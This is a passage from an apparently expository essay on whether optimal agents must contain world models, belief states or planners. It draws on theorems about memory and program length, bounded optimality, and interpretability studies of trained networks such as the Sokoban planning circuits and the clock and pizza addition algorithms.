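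The agents with memory nearly always kept track of the domain once they had evidence about it. Their success rates are harder to interpret, because a recurrent network that was told the domain also succeeded only 78% of the time. The recurrent agents' failures therefore probably had more to do with training than with missing information. The same is probably true of the agent without memory, which could have succeeded half the time by always choosing "up" but often hesitated at the fork or went back into the corridor.

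The last two columns test a second theorem, that the local transition probabilities can be calculated from the agent's memory. The theorem assumes that the memory already contains enough information to predict the values of a set of extra goals, chosen so that each value is an average over possible next states. With enough of these averages, one can calculate the probabilities. The assumption therefore already contains most of the conclusion, and doing well on ordinary goals doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. In ForkWorld, the memories did contain some of this information, but the errors remained substantial.

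### Distinctions without probabilities

Nayebi concludes that an agent must have a world model and "belief-like memory" to perform well. The proofs support this only in a weak sense. The coin agent could make the best possible bets on all three tests by storing A after two heads, B after one of each and C after two tails, then looking up the right bet for each letter and test.

The same program would also be optimal for a coin that lands heads 90% or 10% of the time. After two heads, the probability that the next toss is heads would then be 0.89, but the right bets are unchanged. So these bets don't determine whether the letter A stands for 0.765 or 0.89. Lotteries with known odds would distinguish the two coins, but the program could handle those lotteries with a larger table.

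To represent a probability in a more substantial sense, the agent would need a quantity that it could also use for bets it hadn't prepared for, and that it updated correctly after each new toss. The memory theorems don't require either ability. They imply that, if the tests separate every pair of beliefs, an observer could work out the agent's belief from its memory, but an observer could also do this from a strip of paper with the two tosses written on it.

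## Limits on program size and computation

Two coin tosses written on a strip of paper satisfied the memory theorems, and sixteen stored numbers were enough for the commuter. This was possible because the theorems don't limit how a program stores its answers. To constrain the algorithm, a theorem also needs a premise about the program. The natural candidates are limits on the program's length and on the time it takes to choose an action.

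### Altair's unfinished theorem

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair sketches what such a theorem might look like. Every program in a given class is run for t steps in every environment in a given class. The only programs kept are those that come within ε of ideal performance overall and are at most L bits long.

The length limit L is meant to rule out lookup tables, which need a row for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, a table needs over a billion rows for sequences of 30 steps, while a program that computes its answers stays the same length. But if L is too small, no program does well, so Altair never sets it below the length of an ideal agent's program.

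An "agent" here, much as in Garrabrant's question, is a program with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. Altair wants a measure of how closely a program fits this description, perhaps scoring a lookup table 0 and an ideal agent 1. The theorem would give the minimum score that a surviving program can have. Ideally, this minimum would approach 1 as t grows, ε shrinks and L falls to the length of the ideal agent.

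Altair doesn't call this a conjecture yet, because most of the objects in it, including the measure of agent structure, still lack definitions. It might also be false. Some programs with no agent structure might perform perfectly in the limit, or the answer might depend on which quantity reaches its limit first. The environments also have to be varied enough that no simple rule works in all of them, the way keeping to the left-hand wall always gets a program out of mazes without loops. LessWrong's page on the problem, last edited in March 2026, still states it as a question.

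### Policies that keep up with a growing world

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a small theorem of this kind. Performance in a fixed finite environment implies nothing about a policy's structure, because a long enough lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the best policy. The theorem therefore uses an infinite series of environments, each containing the one before, and is about how a policy's performance grows along the series. *Performance* is the sum of the policy's probabilities of success over all starting states and goals.

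For example, suppose an agent has a red button and a green button, and each goal is a code, such as red-green-green, that it must enter without a mistake. Stage n includes all codes of up to n presses. Only the set of goals grows here, but the proof still works. Stage 30 has about 2.1 billion codes, and an agent that always presses red gets 30 of them right, one for each length.

Suppose the agent has a table with a million rows and presses red whenever its situation isn't listed. The table includes at most a million codes, and the agent always presses red on the rest. It therefore gets at most 1,000,030 codes right at stage 30, and this limit rises by only one per stage. In general, a finite table can beat always taking its default action by at most a fixed amount, so a policy whose lead over every single-action policy keeps growing can't be a finite table with a default.

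To draw a conclusion about structure from this, the theorem assumes that the policy is a *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The input encodes the goal and the history so far, and the state the machine ends in determines the action. A policy that isn't a table must assign each of at least two actions to infinitely many inputs, which a finite automaton can do only by using loops. The automaton for a table can be drawn as a tree whose only loop is at the end, where all unlisted inputs arrive. The robust policy needs more structure than this, which the post describes as two distinct cycles, one for each action, although it also counts a single loop through two states with different actions.

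A machine with three states can enter every code. Suppose its input lists each colour of the code next to the button the agent pressed at that position, or a blank if the agent hasn't got there yet. The machine stays in its starting state until it reaches a blank, then moves to a "red" or "green" state according to the colour beside the blank, and stays there. It has the loops that the theorem requires, but it only follows a pattern that holds for all codes, without predicting what the buttons do or comparing plans. As the post notes, this falls far short of an agent. A similar result holds for automata with a stack for memory, but the post leaves the extension to Turing machines, which can run any algorithm, for future work.

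### Counting the bits

How much does a length limit achieve in an ordinary planning problem? Take a world with ten states and four actions, where each action leads from each state to one definite next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of five states to visit in order, in as few steps as possible. (If there were no hurry, an agent could just move at random.) There are 100,000 such goals, and at least three ways to write an optimal program:

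| Program | What it stores | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | An action for every goal, number of targets already reached, and current state | 100,000 × 5 × 10 × 2 = 10 million |
| Route table | An action for every current state and next target | 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 |
| Planner | The next state for every state and action | 10 × 4 × log₂ 10 ≈ 133, plus the code for planning |

The route table and the planner also each need a few instructions for marking targets as done. A limit of 10,000 bits rules out the full table but leaves the other two. The planner's data are 67 bits shorter than the route table, but the planner also needs a search routine, which in any ordinary programming language takes more than 67 bits (about eight characters of text). So the route table is probably the shorter program.

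This poses a difficulty for Altair's limit. If the planner is the ideal agent, the route table performs just as well and is shorter, so making the other conditions stricter never rules it out. Its padded versions may even make up most of the programs that remain. If the language ignores any bits after the end of a program, a program that is 100 bits shorter has 2¹⁰⁰ times as many padded versions below the same limit.

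In a larger world, the planner is the shorter program. With 1,000 states and four actions, the route table takes 2 million bits and the transition table about 40,000. The transition table determines all the shortest routes, so the planner is in effect a compressed route table, and its planning code adds far fewer bits than the compression saves. Altair hopes for this kind of result when suggesting that the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter program.

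*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns the length argument into a method for an observer who knows a program's length but can't read its code. A table that lists N inputs and N outputs, all different, needs at least 2N log₂(2N) bits, even with the best encoding. A 10,000-bit program that gives the correct outputs for 502 such inputs is therefore not a table of this kind. But the bound assumes that the table stores its inputs. If the rows are in a known order, the table needs to store only the outputs, which is why the full table above needs only 10 million bits.

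A program can also consist mostly of a lookup table without being one. The discussion under the post considers a program that squares the last digit of a number by extracting the digit and looking up its square in a ten-row table. The post's author counts this as really computing the function, because the program does not have a row for every possible number. By the same standard, the route table really computes its policy, since it works out the next target before looking anything up.

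Program length also depends on the programming language, as it did for AIXI's prior. In a language with a built-in instruction for finding shortest routes, the planner would be the shorter program even with ten states. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* describes an extreme case in which training favours simpler value functions and the choice of language can push the probability of an AI with catastrophic values as close to 0 or 1 as one likes. The choice among ordinary languages won't close a gap between 40,000 bits and 2 million, but it can easily decide which program is shorter when they differ by 67 bits.

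### When the rules are simpler than the answers

An agent may not be able to use even a short description of its world. Suppose an agent sees a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables. It can take $1, or it can set the variables one at a time and get $2 if the formula comes out true. The rules of this world are short, since checking a finished assignment is easy. But to choose the best first move, the agent has to know whether any of the roughly 10³⁰ possible assignments makes the formula true.

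Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, build a class of worlds in which a small, shallow circuit of logic gates can compute the rules, but computing the optimal policy is NP-complete. A fast method for computing that policy would therefore give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They also build worlds in which a small, shallow circuit can compute both the rules and the optimal policy, so a program for one of these worlds can be optimal without planning.

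Liberatore (2011) proves in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* that some compactly described worlds have no compact optimal policy, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a ladder of increasingly hard classes of problems) collapses, which is considered unlikely. Policies here are circuits that turn the current state, and possibly the past ones, into an action, and "no compact policy" means that no fixed power of the description's size bounds the size of the circuit needed. Showing that optimal policies are hard to find wouldn't be enough to prove this, because, as Liberatore points out, a hard problem can have a short solution. For example, whether a given program ever halts is a single bit, however hard it is to discover.

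A short program can still plan optimally in such a world by storing the rules and trying every possible plan, but it may take impractically long. There might therefore be no program that is optimal, short and fast. In that case, a useful theorem would have to be about the best program that is short and fast.

### Deadlines

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define a *bounded-optimal* agent as one whose program does best among all the programs its machine can run. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the right move if it had enough time, but in a tournament it would lose on time long before then. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it for a PC with eight megabytes of memory.

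They do identify the best program for a simpler kind of machine, which has a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known average quality. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. For example, if the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the best program runs the 5-second procedure when it has 6 seconds and the 7-second procedure when it has 8.

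If the deadline is uncertain, an agent can do better by running several procedures in turn, so that it has a rough answer ready while it works on a better one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. When about six letters arrived per minute, a sequence of neural networks, each slower and more accurate than the last, did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

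This does constrain the program, but the procedures themselves are black boxes. Whether one of them plans or looks up an answer matters only through its speed and quality. In the world with 1,000 states, suppose that reading one stored entry takes a millisecond. The planner may have to read all 4,000 transitions before it finds a route, which takes four seconds. The route table needs one reading. Which program is best then depends on the machine and the deadline:

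| | 100,000 bits of memory | 10 million bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds per move | Planner | Either |
| 0.1 seconds per move | Neither fits | Route table |

In the bottom left cell, the best program would be a compromise, such as searching only nearby states or storing routes to the most common targets.

So a time limit can favour stored answers over planning, which is the opposite of what a length limit does. Programmers make use of this trade-off. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* mentions that a giant lookup table makes sense when computing time is plentiful during setup and scarce later. With enough memory, the planner could spend a little over an hour working out the first step of every route, store the results, and never search again. An observer who arrived afterwards would find only a route table in use.

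Russell and Subramanian worried that strict bounded optimality depends too much on the details of the machine, so they also defined an *asymptotic* version. A program meets this standard if, in every sufficiently complex environment, it would do at least as well as any rival when given a machine that is faster (or has more memory) by some fixed factor. This removes small differences between machines, but it doesn't settle whether the planner or the route table is better. As states are added, the planner's search gets longer while the route table still needs only one lookup, so no fixed increase in speed is enough for the planner to keep meeting a tight deadline. The route table's size grows roughly with the square of the number of states, while the planner's size grows only a little faster than the number of states, so the route table will eventually outgrow any fixed increase in memory when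 memory is tight.

They write that the details of the best programs "may be rather arcane", and that learning will play a large part in finding them.

### What would single out a planner

A theorem that singles out planning as the required algorithm would need several assumptions. The first is that goals arrive while the program is running and are too varied to prepare for. By Harwood and colleagues' formula, an optimal policy for one target in the ten-state world takes 20 bits. An agent that only ever had to reach six of the states could therefore store all its routes in 120 bits, which is less than the planner needs for its transition table alone, without counting its code.

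The world would also have to be large without being too regular. If the 1,000 states form a 25-by-40 grid and the actions are steps north, south, east and west, the agent can reach any target by closing the north-south distance and then the east-west distance. This rule is shorter than either table and requires no search. In worlds like the one with the logical formula, however, search may take too long to be useful. Planning has an advantage between these two cases, when the agent has time to search but not enough memory to store the results.

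Even then, to conclude that a nearly optimal program plans, one would have to show that every program that doesn't plan falls short of the best one by more than the permitted amount. Russell and Subramanian prove that if a learning method finds nearly the best procedures and estimates their quality well, the program assembled from them does nearly as well as the best one. This guarantee is useful to an engineer, but the two programs could still work differently inside.

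The answer also depends on what counts as planning. Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a separate part of the system that accepts a goal from a broad range and returns a plan. He doesn't mean trying every possible action. He also wouldn't accept a proof that assumes a fully visible state or a manageable number of states, so even a complete theorem about the 1,000-state world wouldn't satisfy him. A proof could, however, use regularities of the physical world, such as the time influences take to travel.

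Flint, whose program mixes modelling with planning, thinks it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to separate the two. Another example in the comments under Wentworth's post suggests why efficiency might have this effect. A computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and varies them for the next day. It is hard to point to a world model or a planner in this process. To go faster, the computer could use video from the robots to train a predictor of how a new design would perform, then search for designs with good predictions. It would then clearly have both. This would save days of trials with real robots, a saving that neither a limit on program length nor a deadline for each move takes into account. But the same comment ends with the suspicion that an explicit model with explicit search is just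 one way of organising information in order to act.

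## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can examine a trained network for structures that the theorems neither require nor rule out. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, and the numbers these units produce are its *activations*. Training adjusts the *weights*, the strengths of the connections between units. The designers choose the architecture and the training task, but not the resulting algorithm.

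### Probes and interventions

The most common tool is the *linear probe*. A researcher records a network's activations on many inputs, fits a weighted sum of them to a quantity of interest, such as the probability that a coin favours heads, and tests the formula on new inputs. If the formula predicts the quantity accurately, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. The network may still not use it, a possibility reflected in the title of a 2026 paper about language-model agents, *Represented but Not Used*.

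A powerful enough probe could recover the probability from a network that only stored its inputs, because the probe would do the calculation itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with controls, such as the same probe applied to the raw input, an untrained network or shuffled data.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads a different value, then checks whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the quantity affects behaviour, but the network could have either calculated it or looked it up. Finding out which requires tracing how the weights turn one set of activations into the next, which is slow even for small networks.

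### Networks that match a Bayes-optimal agent

If each training episode uses a new, randomly drawn task, training rewards a network for its average performance over the tasks, which is the Bayesian standard. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step, on 14 tasks with known Bayes-optimal solutions. Ten tasks involved predicting the next observation, such as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and four involved choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost identical to those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

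Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal states by testing whether each agent could *simulate* the other. Agent M simulates agent N if N's memory states can be translated into M's so that the translated states update correctly with each input and lead to the same outputs. The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks well, but the networks didn't always simulate the Bayes-optimal agents, probably because the networks stored unnecessary information. A Bayes-optimal agent ignores the order of the tosses, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. A network may be in a different state after each sequence, and a translation can't map the Bayes-optimal agent's single state to both.

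This fits the memory theorems quite well. The networks kept the distinctions they needed, but their training didn't reward them for dropping the others, so they didn't satisfy the premise of minimal memory.

In the slot-machine tasks, the memory states of untrained networks often translated into Bayes-optimal states about as well as those of trained networks. A large random network tends to enter a different state after every history, so its state records the history, like the strip of paper with the tosses written on it. A match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too, as they did for the trained networks.

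What a network learns also depends on what its training rewards. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to training that produced agents sensitive to risk, or to their own lack of knowledge about a situation, in ways a Bayes-optimal agent is not.

### Belief states in transformers

Language models are transformers, which read text as a series of *tokens* (words or parts of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. It can also use its activations for earlier tokens. It has no single memory state that has to carry forward all the information from earlier tokens, so the theorems about memory don't apply to it directly.

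In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers. They generated strings of letters from a process with three hidden states and trained a transformer to predict the next letter. A belief assigns a probability to each of the three states, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs for this process form a fractal. A linear probe of the transformer's last layer reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs before fitting the probe, its output collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

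Their other process is a better test. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can have 36 different beliefs. Many of these give the same probabilities for the next bit but can still differ about later bits, as with the coin that had landed heads twice or four times. A network that kept only what it needed for the next bit could merge beliefs that agree about that bit. But distances between the beliefs explained the distances between the transformer's representations much better than distances between next-bit predictions did (R² of 0.95 against 0.31, where 1 is a perfect fit).

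Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformer updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require the geometry they found in the trained transformer.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models that had not been trained on such processes. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Near the end of the sequences, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

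The researchers then replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions with beliefs from a different sequence. The models' predictions shifted to those the new beliefs implied, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. So the models use something in this part of their activations, at least to predict the next letter. Whether they use the rest of the belief for later predictions is unresolved.

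The models' predictions were less impressive than their probe scores. For a typical process, the main model in the study, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted only about as well as a rule that uses only the last four letters or so. This seems to be partly because its activations contained more information than its output used. But the probe scores may also be inflated, since they were surprisingly high for most kinds of process even when each letter was random or depended only on the one before.

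There is less evidence from natural language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on 400,000 of these documents. A probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49.

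However, a transformer trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the 0.49 therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the text, and only about 0.08 from learning which directions follow which. The average activations for the eight directions gave clearer evidence of the ring, since the true order fitted them best out of 2,520 possible circular orders.

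*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief states in a large language model without any planted process. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

### A planner in a model-free agent

Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that one could extract a world model from an agent that achieves enough goals, but it doesn't establish whether the agent uses such a model to plan. The clearest case of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

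Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained on Sokoban by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activations than from the board itself.

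When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends as the network computed, and longer routes replaced blocked ones. If the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its routes improved during the wait.

Bush and colleagues also designed levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's activations so that the probes decoded the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases.

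*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the weights of a network of the same design. The network has 96 *channels*, each with one number for every square of the board, and 59 of them hold planned paths. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by about 10%.

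The weights extend each path square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so another path can replace it. This requires the weights to encode where each push moves a box. Model-free training therefore produced part of a transition model and a search that uses it. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

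This is the kind of procedure that Wentworth and Altair hoped to derive from good performance, but it doesn't fully match the textbook version. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in Sokoban, so an observer would say that it values short routes. It does prefer them, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the numbers that represent the paths, so the network doesn't store the preference as a utility. The network takes the shorter route because that route usually connects the box to the target first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes.

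The architecture probably helped too, because its units form a grid like the board's, it applies the same weights at every square, and it runs its layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another architecture and in a small version of Pac-Man, but consider it an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

Taufeeque and colleagues' work also shows that probes can be misleading, because the earlier ones had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. Intervening with a probe for the agent's own movements changed its next move in 21% of cases, compared with 53% for changing the corresponding channels directly.

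### Two ways to add

In *modular addition*, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 when there are 12 numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers, which gives only 3,481 possible pairs to add. The networks typically placed the numbers around circles, but they didn't all use the circles in the same way.

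With 12 numbers, the *clock* algorithm adds 10 and 3 by adding their angles, 300 degrees and 90 degrees. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The *pizza* algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites still cause errors, so the network combines several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of sums, and three circles together gave it for 91%.

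Which algorithm a network learned depended on details of its architecture. The clock has to multiply activations, which a transformer can do with *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. When Zhong and colleagues fixed attention at a constant value, the network learned the pizza algorithm. For one isolated circle of that network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Some of their other networks used neither method.

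So good performance on every possible input did not determine the algorithm, even for a task this small and regular. The networks differ slightly in behaviour, because a pizza network's score for the correct answer falls as the two numbers get closer to being opposites. But if a clock network and a pizza network both answer every input correctly, an observer can't tell them apart from their answers alone.

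McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each unit responds to a set of roughly equivalent answers, and only the correct answer belongs to the sets of all the active units.

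This claim goes beyond the fact that all the networks add, because it implies that the number of different circles a network needs grows with the logarithm of how many numbers there are. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. An exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no learned placement of the numbers, which use every possible circle.

McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that use the same search method but store their data differently. Counting them as one algorithm is reasonable for describing what such networks have in common. It is less useful for predicting which sums will be difficult for a particular network, where the difference between clock and pizza matters. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the pizza's angle-doubling step by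 checking every input, but did not explain how the units carry it out.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

To test whether good predictions imply a consistent world model, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The models nearly always suggested legal turns and could find routes between new pairs of places. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' output, it contained streets that couldn't exist.

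The tests resembled the conditions for a minimal perfect predictor: two routes should allow the same continuations if and only if they end at the same junction. The models often failed these tests, and this made them worse at handling detours. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of turns, one model's success rate fell from almost 100% to about two thirds. Models trained on random wanderings, which cover more unusual situations than efficient trips do, coped better.

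In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' orbits, which it did well. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. The formula that best fitted its answers was nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

These results are consistent with the theorems about world models, which assume that the agent does well on every goal up to some depth or after every intervention. The taxi model doesn't meet that assumption, because it stops doing well when it has to take a detour. The results show how much the theorems depend on the assumption, since a system can perform very well on typical inputs and still fall far short of it.

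### Lookup tables of shallow circuits

The March 2026 LessWrong post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* argues that language models are capable without having an agent's structure. Its author would have expected systems this capable to pursue goals relentlessly, and thinks that current models don't. The post proposes that a model stores an enormous number of short procedures and selects and runs some of them for each token it produces. None can involve many successive steps, because the number of layers is fixed. The evidence is mostly impressions of behaviour, for instance that models try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to devise a new one.

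This would be a table of procedures instead of answers, which makes it harder to rule out by length than the lookup tables in Altair's proposal. It also weakens the conclusion. One reply points out that enough logic gates in the right arrangement can make up any program, so a system built from shallow parts need not be shallow itself. Another reply says that human thinking also consists largely of crude heuristics, and that what matters is how the thoughts work together.

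Much of the dispute concerns how a model can carry a calculation from one token to the next. The author regards the token as a bottleneck because it conveys only about ten bits. Commenters object that a model can also use its internal activations for earlier tokens, which hold far more. The author concedes that long chains of written reasoning allow many more successive steps, and hasn't worked out how this affects the argument. Since the whole system includes the text it writes and rereads, we can't infer whether it plans from a limit on what happens within one token.

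The Sokoban network shows that short, simple operations can amount to planning. Each of its weights only passes a number to a neighbouring square or another channel, and repeating this produces the network's search.

### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, even if they have different architectures or one learns from images and another from text. Nayebi relates the convergence corollary to this hypothesis.

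The main evidence comes from comparing which items different models represent as similar. With 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, researchers can list the ten others that an image model represents most similarly to each photograph, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption. They then count how many of the listed captions belong to the listed photographs. Unrelated lists would have an average of 0.1 matches. The number of matches tends to increase as models get better.

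Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between models increase with model size partly because larger models have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the higher the best match is likely to be by chance. They corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for randomly paired inputs. Neighbour overlap still increased with model size, but the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes, models became more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

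However, the correction may have removed the trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best match over all layers can do this, and conclude that overall convergence remains an open question. They also point out that the original hypothesis claims a very strong kind of agreement, while neighbour overlap is evidence for one of the weakest kinds.

According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence that models' representations converge is overwhelming, but there is no consensus on what they converge to. They may converge to a shared picture of reality, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations don't establish this, since some of the similarity may come from accidental correlations.

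Even full agreement between representations wouldn't show that two models use the same algorithm. If a clock network and a pizza network arrange the numbers on the same circle, every number has the same neighbours in both, so a comparison of these representations would find perfect agreement, even though the networks process them differently afterwards. By contrast, Mikulik and colleagues' networks gave almost the same predictions as a Bayes-optimal agent, but their memories kept distinctions that the agent's did not.

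Most tests of the Platonic representation hypothesis use images and text, so they provide little evidence about agents. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to test the hypothesis on networks that predict the effects of actions.
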